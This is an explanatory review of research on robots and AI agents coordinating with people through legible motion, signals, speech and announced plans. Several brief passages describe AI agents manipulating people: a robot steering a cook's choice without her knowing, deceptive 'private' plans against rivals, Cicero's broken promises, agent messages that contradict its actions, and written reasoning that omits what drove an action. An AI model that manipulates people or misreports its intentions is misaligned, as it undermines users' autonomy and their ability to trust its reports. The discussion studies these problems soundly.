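A robot that arranges the work so that a person has to reveal her goal is influencing her, perhaps without her knowing. Suppose she hasn't decided between stew and salad. If the robot does all the jobs that the two dishes share, she has to choose sooner than she wanted to. If it has also put a bowl in front of her, she may make salad because the bowl is there. The robot would then take her choice as evidence of a goal it helped create. It can't account for this, because it calculates as if she had the goal from the start.

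Ghose and colleagues don't discuss whether such steering is acceptable. Their cooking robot tends to choose actions that suit many recipes, which limits the harm if its guess is wrong but doesn't protect her freedom to decide when she likes. The hide-and-seek robot goes further by moving out of sight so that the hider will behave as if unobserved. Players of a game accept such tricks, but a colleague probably wouldn't.

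Questions influence people too. Someone who hears "stew or salad?" may forget she had thought of making pasta. But she knows the robot has asked her something, and she can say she hasn't decided. Mirsky and colleagues argue that users should be able to limit an agent's choices without specifying every action. For example, a user could let the robot fetch and carry freely but require it to ask before doing anything meant to find out what she wants.

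## How can an agent's actions show what it intends?

A robot that knows a cook wants an onion can still get in her way if she doesn't know that it is fetching one. Yu and colleagues found that people do little better than chance at inferring an agent's goal when the agent makes no effort to reveal it. The robot could reveal its goal by speaking or switching on a light, but since it has to move anyway, it can also choose movements that make its goal obvious.

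### Predictable, legible and explicable behaviour

A robot can move as people expect without making its goal clear. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that predictability and legibility are different properties and can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares predictable motion to the quick scrawl people expect in a diary, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting someone uses in a note for a stranger.

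Both definitions rely on a cost, *C*, which stands for whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost, and any path's score is

predictability = exp(−*C*).

For legibility, the robot applies inverse planning to its own movements. It uses the formula for the hunter on the track, with *b* set to 1, to work out how probable an observer would think each goal at each moment. The most legible path makes this probability as high as possible for the true goal, as early as possible:

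legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to *t*) × *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The weight *f*(*t*) can be the time remaining, so that early moments count most.

Behaviour is *explicable* if it fits the observer's idea of the task, including what the agent can do. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, give the example of a robot that takes a roundabout route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall on the direct one. The detour is sensible, but it puzzles an observer who hasn't thought about the arm.

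Chakraborti and colleagues also define predictability more narrowly than Dragan's team, by counting the ways the agent could still finish. Suppose a robot that never moves backwards has to reach a square two steps ahead and one to the right. All three shortest routes are explicable. If the robot steps forward first, two of them remain possible. If it steps right first, only one does, so an observer can predict the rest of the route.

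| | Does the observer know the goal? | What the agent aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | Yes | A plan that also makes sense under the observer's model of the task |
| Predictable (narrow sense) | Yes | As few remaining ways to finish as possible |
| Legible | No | As few remaining goals as possible |

Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that explicability matters less as people get used to a robot's quirks. Legibility stays useful, because even someone who knows the robot well can't tell which goal it has today.

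### A reach between two cups

Suppose two cups stand on a table, 40 cm in front of a robot's hand. The blue cup is 4 cm to the left of centre and the green cup is 4 cm to the right. The robot wants the green one. The straight path is 40.2 cm long and is the most predictable. A more legible path heads diagonally until the hand is 10 cm forward and 10 cm to the right, then goes straight to the green cup. It is 44.7 cm long. (A real robot would round off the corner.)

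At the corner, the hand is 30.6 cm from the green cup and 33.1 cm from the blue one. The cups were equally far away at the start, so the detour adds 2.5 cm more to the blue route than to the green one. The posterior probability of green is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2.5)), or 0.92. The table gives this probability at three moments on each path.

| Distance forward | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
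| 10 cm | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 20 cm | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 30 cm | 0.90 | 0.98 |

If the hand moves forward at a steady speed, the times remaining at these moments are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. With those weights, the legibility score is about 0.66 for the straight path and 0.94 for the bent one. The bent path is only 11% longer, but its predictability score is about 1% of the straight path's. An observer who already knew the robot wanted the green cup would wonder why the hand had swung out.

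Dragan and Srinivasa tested this conflict on 432 people, using videos of a simulated dot, a person's hand, or the hand of a two-armed robot called HERB moving toward one of two objects close together. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and scored higher the sooner they stopped, or zero if they guessed wrong. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while guesses at random moments would average 2.5.

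On average, the straight paths matched people's expectations better than the legible paths did, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. But this didn't hold for HERB, whose legible path matched expectations at least as well. The researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and each imagined a different path. One thought the robot would move one joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the other object to get a grip. The formulas depend on what people expect a robot to minimize, and people may not agree about this for an unfamiliar machine.

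### When exaggeration goes too far

The formula always gives a wider swing a higher score. If the hand went 20 cm to the right instead of 10, the posterior at the corner would rise from 0.92 to 0.99, but the path would be 40% longer than the straight one. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that in some situations no path is the most legible, so a program that kept improving its score would send the hand further and further away.

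Real observers eventually stop comparing the two cups and start to suspect that the robot is broken or wants something else entirely, which the formula doesn't allow for. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap how inefficient the path can be. With a cap of 45 cm on its length, the robot could make the 10 cm swing but not the 20 cm one. In their tests, reported in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), exaggeration within the cap made motion significantly more legible, but exaggeration beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

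Exaggeration doesn't help in every layout. If the robot is reaching for the middle cup of three, the straight path is also the most legible, because a bend in either direction would suggest one of the outer cups. If there are only two cups and an obstacle is on the side away from the wrong one, the most legible path passes closer to the obstacle than people expect, so a designer may have to give up some legibility for safety.

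Videos also leave out a partner with her own work to do. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested the motions on a physical task that a person and a robot did together. The results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made the work more fluent.

### How much effort is a signal worth?

People also exaggerate their movements for a partner. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, explain this as a trade-off. In simplified form, a person chooses the movement that minimizes

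effort of departing from the usual movement + partner's chance of misreading it.

They call this *signalling*, and their theory predicts that people will do it only when a partner is unsure. Suppose a stag hunter's partner is only 50% sure that he will hunt the stag, so she plans to hunt hares. Walking north conspicuously lowers his payoff by 0.1, but if it makes her more than 54.5% sure, they hunt the stag together and he gets 0.9 instead of 0. If she had already been 90% sure, the same effort would have achieved nothing. He also gains nothing by making her surer than she needs to be to join him.

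Pezzulo and colleagues compared their model with data from an experiment in which two people grasped a bottle-shaped object at the same moment. Only one of them, the leader, knew whether to grasp the top or the bottom. Leaders raised their hands higher than usual on the way to the top and kept them lower than usual on the way to the bottom. A model with signalling fitted these movements better than one without it, and it fitted best when the amount of signalling could change during the reach.

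One possible reason is that leaders stopped exaggerating once their partners had understood. In an earlier study by members of the same team, people who knew the goal stopped signalling as their partners became less uncertain. However, the model doesn't include the partner's reactions. Alternatively, the leader may have needed an accurate grip at the end, since an exaggerated movement can miss its target, just as footballers sometimes miss when they try to disguise a penalty kick.

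A good signal also depends on what the partner is unsure about. In simulations with left, centre and right targets, a reach to the left had to bend more, and for longer, to be distinguished from a reach to the centre than from a reach to the right. Someone who misjudged which alternative the partner had in mind might therefore stop signalling too early.

### Showing what a robot has understood

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user moves the arm with a joystick, while the robot infers which object she wants and adds its own movement. The robot has no separate goal to reveal, so it is useful for it to show which goal it has inferred for her.

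Suppose a person steering a robot arm wants a tissue that lies near a cup. If the arm moves efficiently toward the tissue, it also moves toward the cup, so she can't tell whether the robot has understood her. If it has, she keeps steering when she could have let go. If it has misunderstood, she finds out late and has more to correct.

Liu and colleagues' robot can't plan a whole legible path in advance, because it doesn't know what the user will do next. It scores one small move at a time instead, by asking how likely a person would be to make that move if she wanted the inferred object, and how likely if she wanted the most easily confused alternative:

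legibility of a move = log P(move | inferred goal) − log P(move | likeliest alternative).

A score of 0 means that the move would be equally likely for either object. The robot then picks the move with the highest value of

λ × legibility − distance left to the inferred goal,

where λ is the weight the designer gives to legibility. With λ at 0, the robot just takes the shortest path. The robot also takes a larger share of the control as it gets closer to the object and more confident about the goal, from 40% up to 80%. If the user lets go of the joystick, it takes over completely.

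In the first experiment, 20 people used a game controller to steer a circle across a screen toward one of two targets that were close together. Each person made five trips at each of three settings, in random order. Halfway through each trip, the program paused and asked whether the robot had understood what they wanted and which target it had inferred. They then made one more trip at each setting and rated it on two ten-point scales.

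| | Standard (λ = 0) | Medium legibility (λ = 5) | High legibility (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Identified the inferred target | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness (out of 10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Collaboration (out of 10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With two targets, 54% is close to chance. Medium legibility reached 96%, which left the high setting little room to improve, and the high setting's 99% wasn't a statistically significant gain. The high setting seemed more intuitive, but people didn't feel that they collaborated any better, and some found it too assertive and preferred the medium setting. Both legible settings also reduced how hard people pushed the stick, with no significant difference between them.

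The identification scores may partly measure trust in the robot. Participants knew which target they wanted, so anyone who assumed the robot had understood them would be right whenever it had. A better test would include trips on which the robot moved confidently toward the wrong target, to see whether people noticed sooner. Liu and colleagues didn't run this test, and they warn that a robot that moves assertively toward the wrong object may be harder to overrule. The omission is serious because catching mistakes early was half the reason for making the motion legible.

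In the second experiment, 15 people steered a real robot arm toward one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion raised the average rating for intuitiveness from 5.08 to 8.25 and for collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. People used 27% less effort on the controller, but each reach took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. That seems worthwhile for someone who finds a joystick tiring. The researchers didn't pause the arm to ask participants which box it had inferred, because stopping it could have put people at risk. They don't say whether any participants had a motor impairment.

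When people can see where a robot is going, their decision to step in seems to depend on the robot's record too. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised an arm that sorted coloured shapes into holes, and they could push it to a different hole at any time. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and 25% for the rest.

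People tended to hold back necessary corrections from the bad robot and make unnecessary ones to the good robot, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the good robot too much and the bad one too little. People were also more sensitive to the good robot's errors when its motion was legible or predictable. A robot can't assume that its user agrees with it just because she can read its movements and doesn't interfere.

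### When the observer can't see the bend

The bent path to the green cup works only if the observer sees the bend. Suppose a cereal box hides the hand until it is 30 cm forward. When the observer first sees the hand, her posterior for green is 0.98 on the bent path and 0.90 on the straight one. The bend therefore raises her posterior by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 if she had seen the hand at the corner. She may also hardly notice the bend if she sits at the side of the table, because the hand then swings directly toward or away from her.

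In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) plan a robot's motion from the observer's position. Their program projects the robot's path and possible goals onto the flat image the observer would see, and calculates the path's legibility in that image. It also accounts for parts of the path where something hides the robot. In large user studies, people found the resulting motions significantly more legible than ones planned for an observer who sees everything. User studies in *Legible Robot Pointing* also found that the benefit of a clearer pointing gesture varied with the observer's viewpoint.

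Many measures of legibility still ignore the observer's position. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compared ten of them with people's guesses. In one test, 640 people watched part of a robot's reach toward one of three objects and guessed which one it was reaching for. Most measures' scores correlated only moderately with how often people guessed correctly. Some correlated negatively, because they also penalized long movements, and people guess better the more of a movement they have seen.

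In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated reaches from one of three angles. The angle affected how often they guessed correctly, but eight of the ten measures gave a reach the same score from every angle. Dragan's measure also wrongly ranked the straighter reach as more legible. The test used only one pair of reaches, and Wallkotter and colleagues didn't tune any measure to their set-up, but the results suggest that a robot should be tested with people before anyone relies on its legibility score.

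An agent's attempt to show what it wants can mislead an observer who cannot see all the objects the agent sees. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2022), in *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry*, give the example of an agent that wants an apple with a pear next to it. The agent takes a wide path toward the apple so that nobody will think it wants the pear. But the observer can see only the apple, so to her the agent seems to be ignoring it and heading for something behind her.

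Their program avoids this by tracking three sets of beliefs separately: what the agent knows about the room, what the observer knows about it, and what the observer would think the agent knows. It uses these to estimate which fruit the observer would expect the agent to take after each possible move. The agent makes a detour only if this would improve the observer's guess enough to justify the extra time. If the observer can see only the apple, the agent goes straight to the apple. If she can see neither fruit, the agent also takes the direct route, because no detour could improve her guess.

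Fukuchi and colleagues first tested the program with neural networks that predicted the target from what an observer would see. Across 695 arrangements of the fruit, the program's motion was easier to interpret than motion planned without considering the observer's view. The advantage appeared only when the agent had information that the observer lacked.

Twelve students then watched the agent from a fixed position. When they could see only the apple, they identified the target sooner from the direct route than from the badly planned detour. They gave few wrong answers to that detour, apparently because it made them wait before answering. When they could see only the pear, the direct route to the apple misled all of them at first, and detours reduced the mistakes. The students rated the two kinds of legible motion about equally, but a study this small can't rule out a modest difference. They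 also had no task besides watching.

### Friends and rivals

A movement that shows a partner what a robot intends also reveals it to a rival, if both have the same view and the same knowledge. By Bayes' rule, they reach the same posterior belief about the robot's intention. When a hospital robot carrying medicine turns early toward one bed, the nurse and every visitor on the ward know which patient the medicine is for.

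Chakraborti and colleagues describe hiding a goal as the reverse of legibility. They call a plan *private* if what the observer sees fits several goals. It is also *secure* if the agent would have produced the same plan for any of those goals.

The difference between a private plan and a secure one matters if a rival has a copy of the robot's planning program. Suppose the robot takes a route that would suit either of two beds, but the program would have chosen a different route for the second. The plan is private but not secure, because the rival can run the program for each bed and see which one produces the route.

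An agent can inform a partner without informing a rival only if the two can see or know different things. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* shows how to use such a difference. In its main example, factories A and B each hold two packages. A truck will deliver two of the four, so there are six possible pairs. The truck's partner can use a barcode database to look up which factory each package came from, but not which package it is. The rival can't tell the packages apart at all.

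If the truck takes one package from each factory, the partner still has four pairs to choose from. If it takes both from A, the partner knows exactly which two they are. The rival has six possibilities either way. The paper scores a plan by

(goals still possible for the rival − goals still possible for the partner) ÷ (number of goals − 1).

The first plan scores (6 − 4) ÷ 5, or 0.4, and the second scores (6 − 1) ÷ 5, or 1, the highest possible score.

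The agent can also set limits in advance. If at least *k* goals must stay possible for the rival and at most *j* for the partner, the rival can give the true goal a probability of at most 1/*k*, and the partner can give it at least 1/*j*. If *k* is 4 and *j* is 2, for example, the rival is at most 25% sure and the partner at least 50% sure. By the standard of the Stag Hunt, 50% wouldn't be enough for the partner to act on.

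In computer tests on three standard planning problems, a search program that set such limits had average scores between 0.24 and 0.36, so the agent usually gave up a good deal of clarity or secrecy. A second program, which finds the best plan of a given length, did better on simpler problems but couldn't handle these three. Nobody tested the plans on people.

The guarantees also rely on strong assumptions. All the goals must be equally likely at first, and both observers must reason perfectly. The agent must know exactly what each observer can sense. If the rival has secretly obtained the barcode database, or the partner tells the rival what it knows, the plan that is clearest to the partner is clearest to the rival as well.

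A rival may also work out how the truck chooses. If the truck can take any two packages and always makes things as clear as it can for its partner, it will always take both from the same factory. A rival who realizes this has only two pairs to consider instead of six, and has a 50% chance of guessing the right one without seeing any barcodes. To prevent this, the truck would sometimes have to take one package from each factory, and its partner would then have four possible pairs to consider.

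## Does it help when an agent states its intentions?

A robot that swings its hand wide on the way to the green cup gives its partner a hint, if she can see the curve. It could also say, "I'm taking the green cup." *The Need for Combining Implicit and Explicit Communication in Cooperative Robotic Systems* (Gildert, Millard and colleagues, 2018) calls such a statement *explicit communication*, in which a sender deliberately passes on information over an established channel, such as speech or a radio link. In *implicit communication*, an observer infers the information from an action.

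A robot can use words to convey things it can't easily show by moving, such as which job it will do next. Gildert and colleagues describe two robots that moved a box together, coordinating only by the forces they felt through it. They did about as well as robots that exchanged reliable messages, but their designers doubted that forces could convey anything much more complicated.

### Text, speech, lights and body motion

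In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared four ways for Spot, a four-legged robot, to show what it would do next. They filmed it turning, setting off, passing a pedestrian and meeting one at a crosswalk. Depending on the video, the robot leaned, crouched or moved its arm; flashed lights; displayed a phrase such as "TURNING LEFT"; or played the same phrase aloud. Each of 210 people watched ten videos online and predicted the robot's next action from six options.

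| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body motion | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

The test favoured words, because someone who had just read "TURNING LEFT" could find "Turn Left" among the options. The high scores therefore mostly show that people could read and hear the phrases. They might not manage this on a noisy street, from behind the robot or in a language they don't know. The researchers also enlarged the robot's display in the videos and didn't tune its body motion to be legible.

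People judged their own understanding poorly. With no signal, they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, although they were nearly always wrong. Body motion tripled their accuracy, but their confidence was slightly lower, at 4.2. Differences in how much they trusted the robot were not statistically significant.

Gildert and colleagues argue that robots should combine implicit and explicit communication, partly because one channel can compensate if the other fails. In the videos, adding a second, matching signal to text, speech or lights didn't make viewers' predictions more accurate. This doesn't refute their argument, because viewers could see the display clearly and had nothing else to attend to.

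### A turn signal and a turning head

Lights did much worse when people had to act on them. In *Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020), people walked down a narrow corridor while a robot came the other way. The robot signalled when it was 4 metres from the person and moved to its left at 2.75 metres. Some people saw a strip of LEDs blink on that side, while others saw an animated head on a screen turn that way. The researchers counted a conflict if the person and robot came within a metre of each other.

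People in North America usually keep to the right, so the robot was moving to the side where most people would go. In preliminary tests of this manoeuvre, the person and the robot came into conflict every time, so anyone who got out of the way had probably understood the signal.

All 11 people who saw the turn signal came into conflict with the robot, compared with eight of the 16 who saw the head turn. The difference was statistically significant, but the head turn still failed half the time. The robot with the turn signal also had no screen, so the two groups met robots that looked different. The researchers excluded 11 of their 38 participants, eight of them because of a software fault.

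A turning head may work better because people already look where they are about to walk. In a busy university building, two of the researchers walked straight toward strangers. They collided or nearly collided in 13 of 43 encounters (30%) when they looked where they were going, and in 36 of 73 (49%) when they looked the other way.

A blinking light needs more explanation because it could mark either the side the robot is about to take or the side it is leaving free. In an earlier study, Hart's team found that people understood the signal after watching the robot make one turn with it. Cohen and colleagues showed their participants a diagram of the signals beforehand, which may partly explain why lights did better in their test.

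The robot in the corridor also gave people very little time. If it and the person approached each other at a combined 1.5 metres per second, the person would have had about 0.8 seconds between the signal and the robot's change of course. In that time the light would have blinked about twice, and the head, which took 1.5 seconds to turn, would have been about halfway round. Signalling at 7 metres, as the robot did in the earlier study, would have given people about 2.8 seconds.

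### Talking and being predictable

People who can't talk to each other often make themselves predictable instead. If two friends agree to meet in a city but forget to say where, each may head for the best-known landmark because the other is likely to think of it too. *Communication and action predictability* (Woźniak and Knoblich, 2022) examines when people rely on predictability and when they talk.

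Pairs played a cooperative version of rock–paper–scissors and scored when they chose the same object. On each turn, the computer blocked one object at random for each player, and neither could see the other's blocked object. Players who choose at random match on a third of turns, or 6 out of 18.

Without communication, the players do best by settling on the same order, such as rock first and paper if rock is blocked. Both choose rock with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and both choose paper with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so they match 5/9 of the time, or 10 turns out of 18. If they can talk, they can match every time, because at least one object is always open to both.

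Woźniak and Knoblich tested 20 pairs with each of three kinds of communication and compared their choices with the choices the same people made when competing.

| Communication allowed | Average matches out of 18 | Choices compared with competitive play |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 7 | More predictable |
| One signal per player per turn | 5.9 for 11 pairs, 10.3 for the other nine | More predictable |
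| Free speech | Close to 18 for almost every pair | Less predictable |

The signal was a green rectangle on the partner's screen, and the pairs had to invent a meaning for it. In one successful pair, one player used it to propose paper and the other used it to propose scissors. Players who sent more informative signals also tended to make more predictable choices, so the two strategies complemented each other. When players could talk freely, one usually proposed an object and the other accepted it or said that it was blocked. They then didn't need to favour any object, and their choices became nearly random.

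People therefore seem to rely on predictability when they have no good way to communicate, and to stop relying on it when they can use words instead. Woźniak and Knoblich warn against extending this to every kind of joint work. In dancing or team sports, where people coordinate their bodies, predictable movement may matter more than talk. A robot in a narrow kitchen also has to coordinate its movements with the people around it, so it should move predictably even if it can speak.

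### When more information doesn't improve the result

Several experiments have found no gain in performance when an agent tells its human partners more. In Amitai, Mirsky and Amir's *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), a person walked to one of four stations, and an agent had to work out which one and bring the right tool. One group saw nothing of the agent's reasoning. Another could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, and a third could press a button to see them.

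Among the 279 people analysed, the groups took nearly the same number of steps and did not differ significantly in time, satisfaction or mental workload. According to the paper's title, the display improved how people perceived the collaboration, but this claim is based on their written comments. Of those who saw no display, 36% expressed confusion about the agent, while 49% of those who always saw the display described deliberately trying to influence the agent. ChatGPT-4o sorted these comments into themes, and one of the researchers checked the results.

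The display may have added little because people could often learn what the agent had concluded by watching where it went. Each time the person stepped away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled the rest. If two stations were equally likely, one step away from the first raised the second to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.025), or 95.2%, just above the 95% at which the agent started to act. The display also showed only the agent's guess about the person's goal, and a statement of the agent's own plan might have helped more.

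In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), people made burgers with an AI agent in a version of Overcooked. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model much less capable than the best models of late 2026. It could write messages of fewer than ten words, and people could send ready-made ones by clicking buttons. The researchers assigned 80 people to four groups that differed in who could send messages, and analysed results from 68. Everyone played with two versions of the agent, one of which had an extra program for inferring the person's habits and plans. The table gives the average of each person's best score in three games.

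| Who could send messages | Without the inference program | With the inference program |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The group without messages did best, and the group with messages in both directions did worst, scoring about 15 points less on average. A team earned that much for one lettuce burger, the burger worth the fewest points. With only 16 to 18 people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. But messages didn't help, even though Zhang and colleagues had chosen burgers with overlapping ingredients so that people would need to communicate.

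Reading the agent's messages is a more likely cause of the loss than sending messages, which can't explain much of it because most people sent fewer than one per game. The agent could write a message every 25 steps in a 500-step game, and most people in the groups that received messages said they found it hard to pay attention to them. They watched what the agent did instead. Some who read the messages found them useful, because they could skip jobs the agent had already claimed.

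The players in Woźniak and Knoblich's game gained much more from talking, but they couldn't see each other's options, and the game paused while they talked. In the burger kitchen, everyone could see what their partner was carrying, and the beef burned if nobody took it off the heat. Talking seems to help most when it tells people something they can't see and they have time to listen.

### Feeling coordinated

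Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, had 60 people play Overcooked with a simple rule-based agent. Half of them could see the agent's intentions on the screen, from its overall goal down to its next movement. This group trusted the agent more and thought it contributed more to the team, but scored no better than the other group.

One measurable effect of the display was that people who saw it pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions, such as picking up an ingredient or serving a dish. They may have wasted less movement because they knew what the agent was about to do, though this earned them no extra points in the game.

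Knowing what an agent will do doesn't make the agent better at the task. In Le Guillou and colleagues' experiment, people who thought the agent contributed more tended to score lower, and the researchers suggest that working alone was more efficient than trying to coordinate with it. Clearly displaying a mediocre plan might therefore lead people to wait for the agent when it would be more efficient to cook on their own.

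In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, giving the agent the inference program didn't significantly change the team's score, but people felt that the agent understood them better. When asked how they could tell, most mentioned how well its actions fitted with theirs, for example that it didn't repeat a job they were already doing. But an agent that avoids duplicating work can still be slow or choose the wrong order to fill.

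This feeling has some value of its own, since people may refuse to work with an agent they find baffling. But if trust rises without any improvement in the agent's work, people could check that work less often than they should, a possibility none of these experiments tested.

Reading messages also takes time from the job. Suppose a cook needs one second to read each message, and one message in 20 saves her a ten-second trip for something the agent is already fetching. A message then saves her half a second on average, less than it takes to read, so she would do better to ignore them all. If the agent wrote only when she seemed to be heading for the same ingredient, and half of those messages saved her the trip, each would save five seconds on average.

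### Can people believe what an agent says it will do?

Talk works well in the Stag Hunt because the hunters' interests coincide, so a partner who says "I'll hunt the stag" has no reason to lie.

Stating an intention works badly when hares are scarce and a hunter who can hunt only hares gains by sending the other hunter to the stag ground. Walking north to fake his intention lowers his payoff, so it is worthwhile only if it works often enough. A false promise takes no effort, so if nobody punishes it, it is worthwhile however rarely it works. If every hare hunter therefore says "stag", a listener who was 50% sure that the speaker would hunt stag is still 50% sure after the promise, and stays with the hares. To be believed, an honest hunter would have to do something that a liar wouldn't find worthwhile, such as walking north for longer.

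(Woźniak and Knoblich didn't let people talk in the competitive games, so their results don't show how far people believe a rival. In the Diplomacy games, people distrusted Cicero more than each other, although it seems to have broken fewer promises.)

An agent that works for someone usually has no competing interest, but what it says can still differ from what it does. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants noticed such mismatches. The researchers suspect hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, but the agent's design may also have contributed. One part of the program chose actions. Another wrote messages based on the game's recent history, the agent's beliefs about the person and some general guidelines, without receiving the plan that the first part was about to carry out.

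A language model's written account of its reasoning may also leave out what drove its action, and someone who read only that account couldn't tell that anything was missing.

People can check some statements against behaviour. In an example from Gildert and colleagues, two people are carrying a box and one shouts "Stop!" The other is likely to interpret the shout differently depending on whether the shouter also tries to stop. Likewise, a robot that says it is going left should start to go left, because its partner may be paying more attention to its movements than to its words.

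### What to announce, and when

A truthful announcement helps the listener as much as a truthful answer to a question, so it helps little when the listener is already almost sure what the agent intends. A robot standing at the sink with a dirty plate doesn't need to announce that it is washing up. It should announce its intention when it claims a job either partner could do, or when it is about to do something its partner wouldn't expect.

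An announcement has to come early enough for the listener to act on it, which the robot in the corridor barely managed. But the earlier an agent announces a plan, the more time there is for the plan to change. If a robot says "I'll get the onion" and then switches to another job without saying so, nobody gets the onion. So an agent that announces its plans must also announce when it drops them, much as the drivers in the convoy had to signal before turning off.

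People who work together soon learn how little they need to say. In Woźniak and Knoblich's game, pairs began with whole sentences and ended with single words. A choice among three equally likely objects contains log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. By the seventh of the 12 rounds, the variety of words that players used, also measured in bits, had fallen to about that level. An agent could likewise give a new partner full explanations and shorten them as the partner learns what to expect.

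An AI agent that works on a computer can also show its whole plan before it acts and wait for approval. None of these experiments tested this approach, but it avoids the time pressure that made messages a burden in the kitchen. Suppose a plan takes the user half a minute to read, and one plan in 20 contains a mistake that would take her 20 minutes to undo. If she always spots the mistake, reading saves her an average of one minute per plan, twice the time it takes. If each plan took five minutes to read, she would save time by skipping them.

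How much detail an agent gives about its plan should depend on what the user could undo. Suppose an assistant wants to archive 300 newsletters and delete 40 emails. A plan that just said "tidy the inbox" would hide any mistake, and the user would probably skim a list of 340 items. A more useful plan would list the 40 deletions and cover the newsletters in a single line, since she can easily get them back. The software could then block any deletion that wasn't on the list, so she wouldn't have to trust the assistant to follow it.
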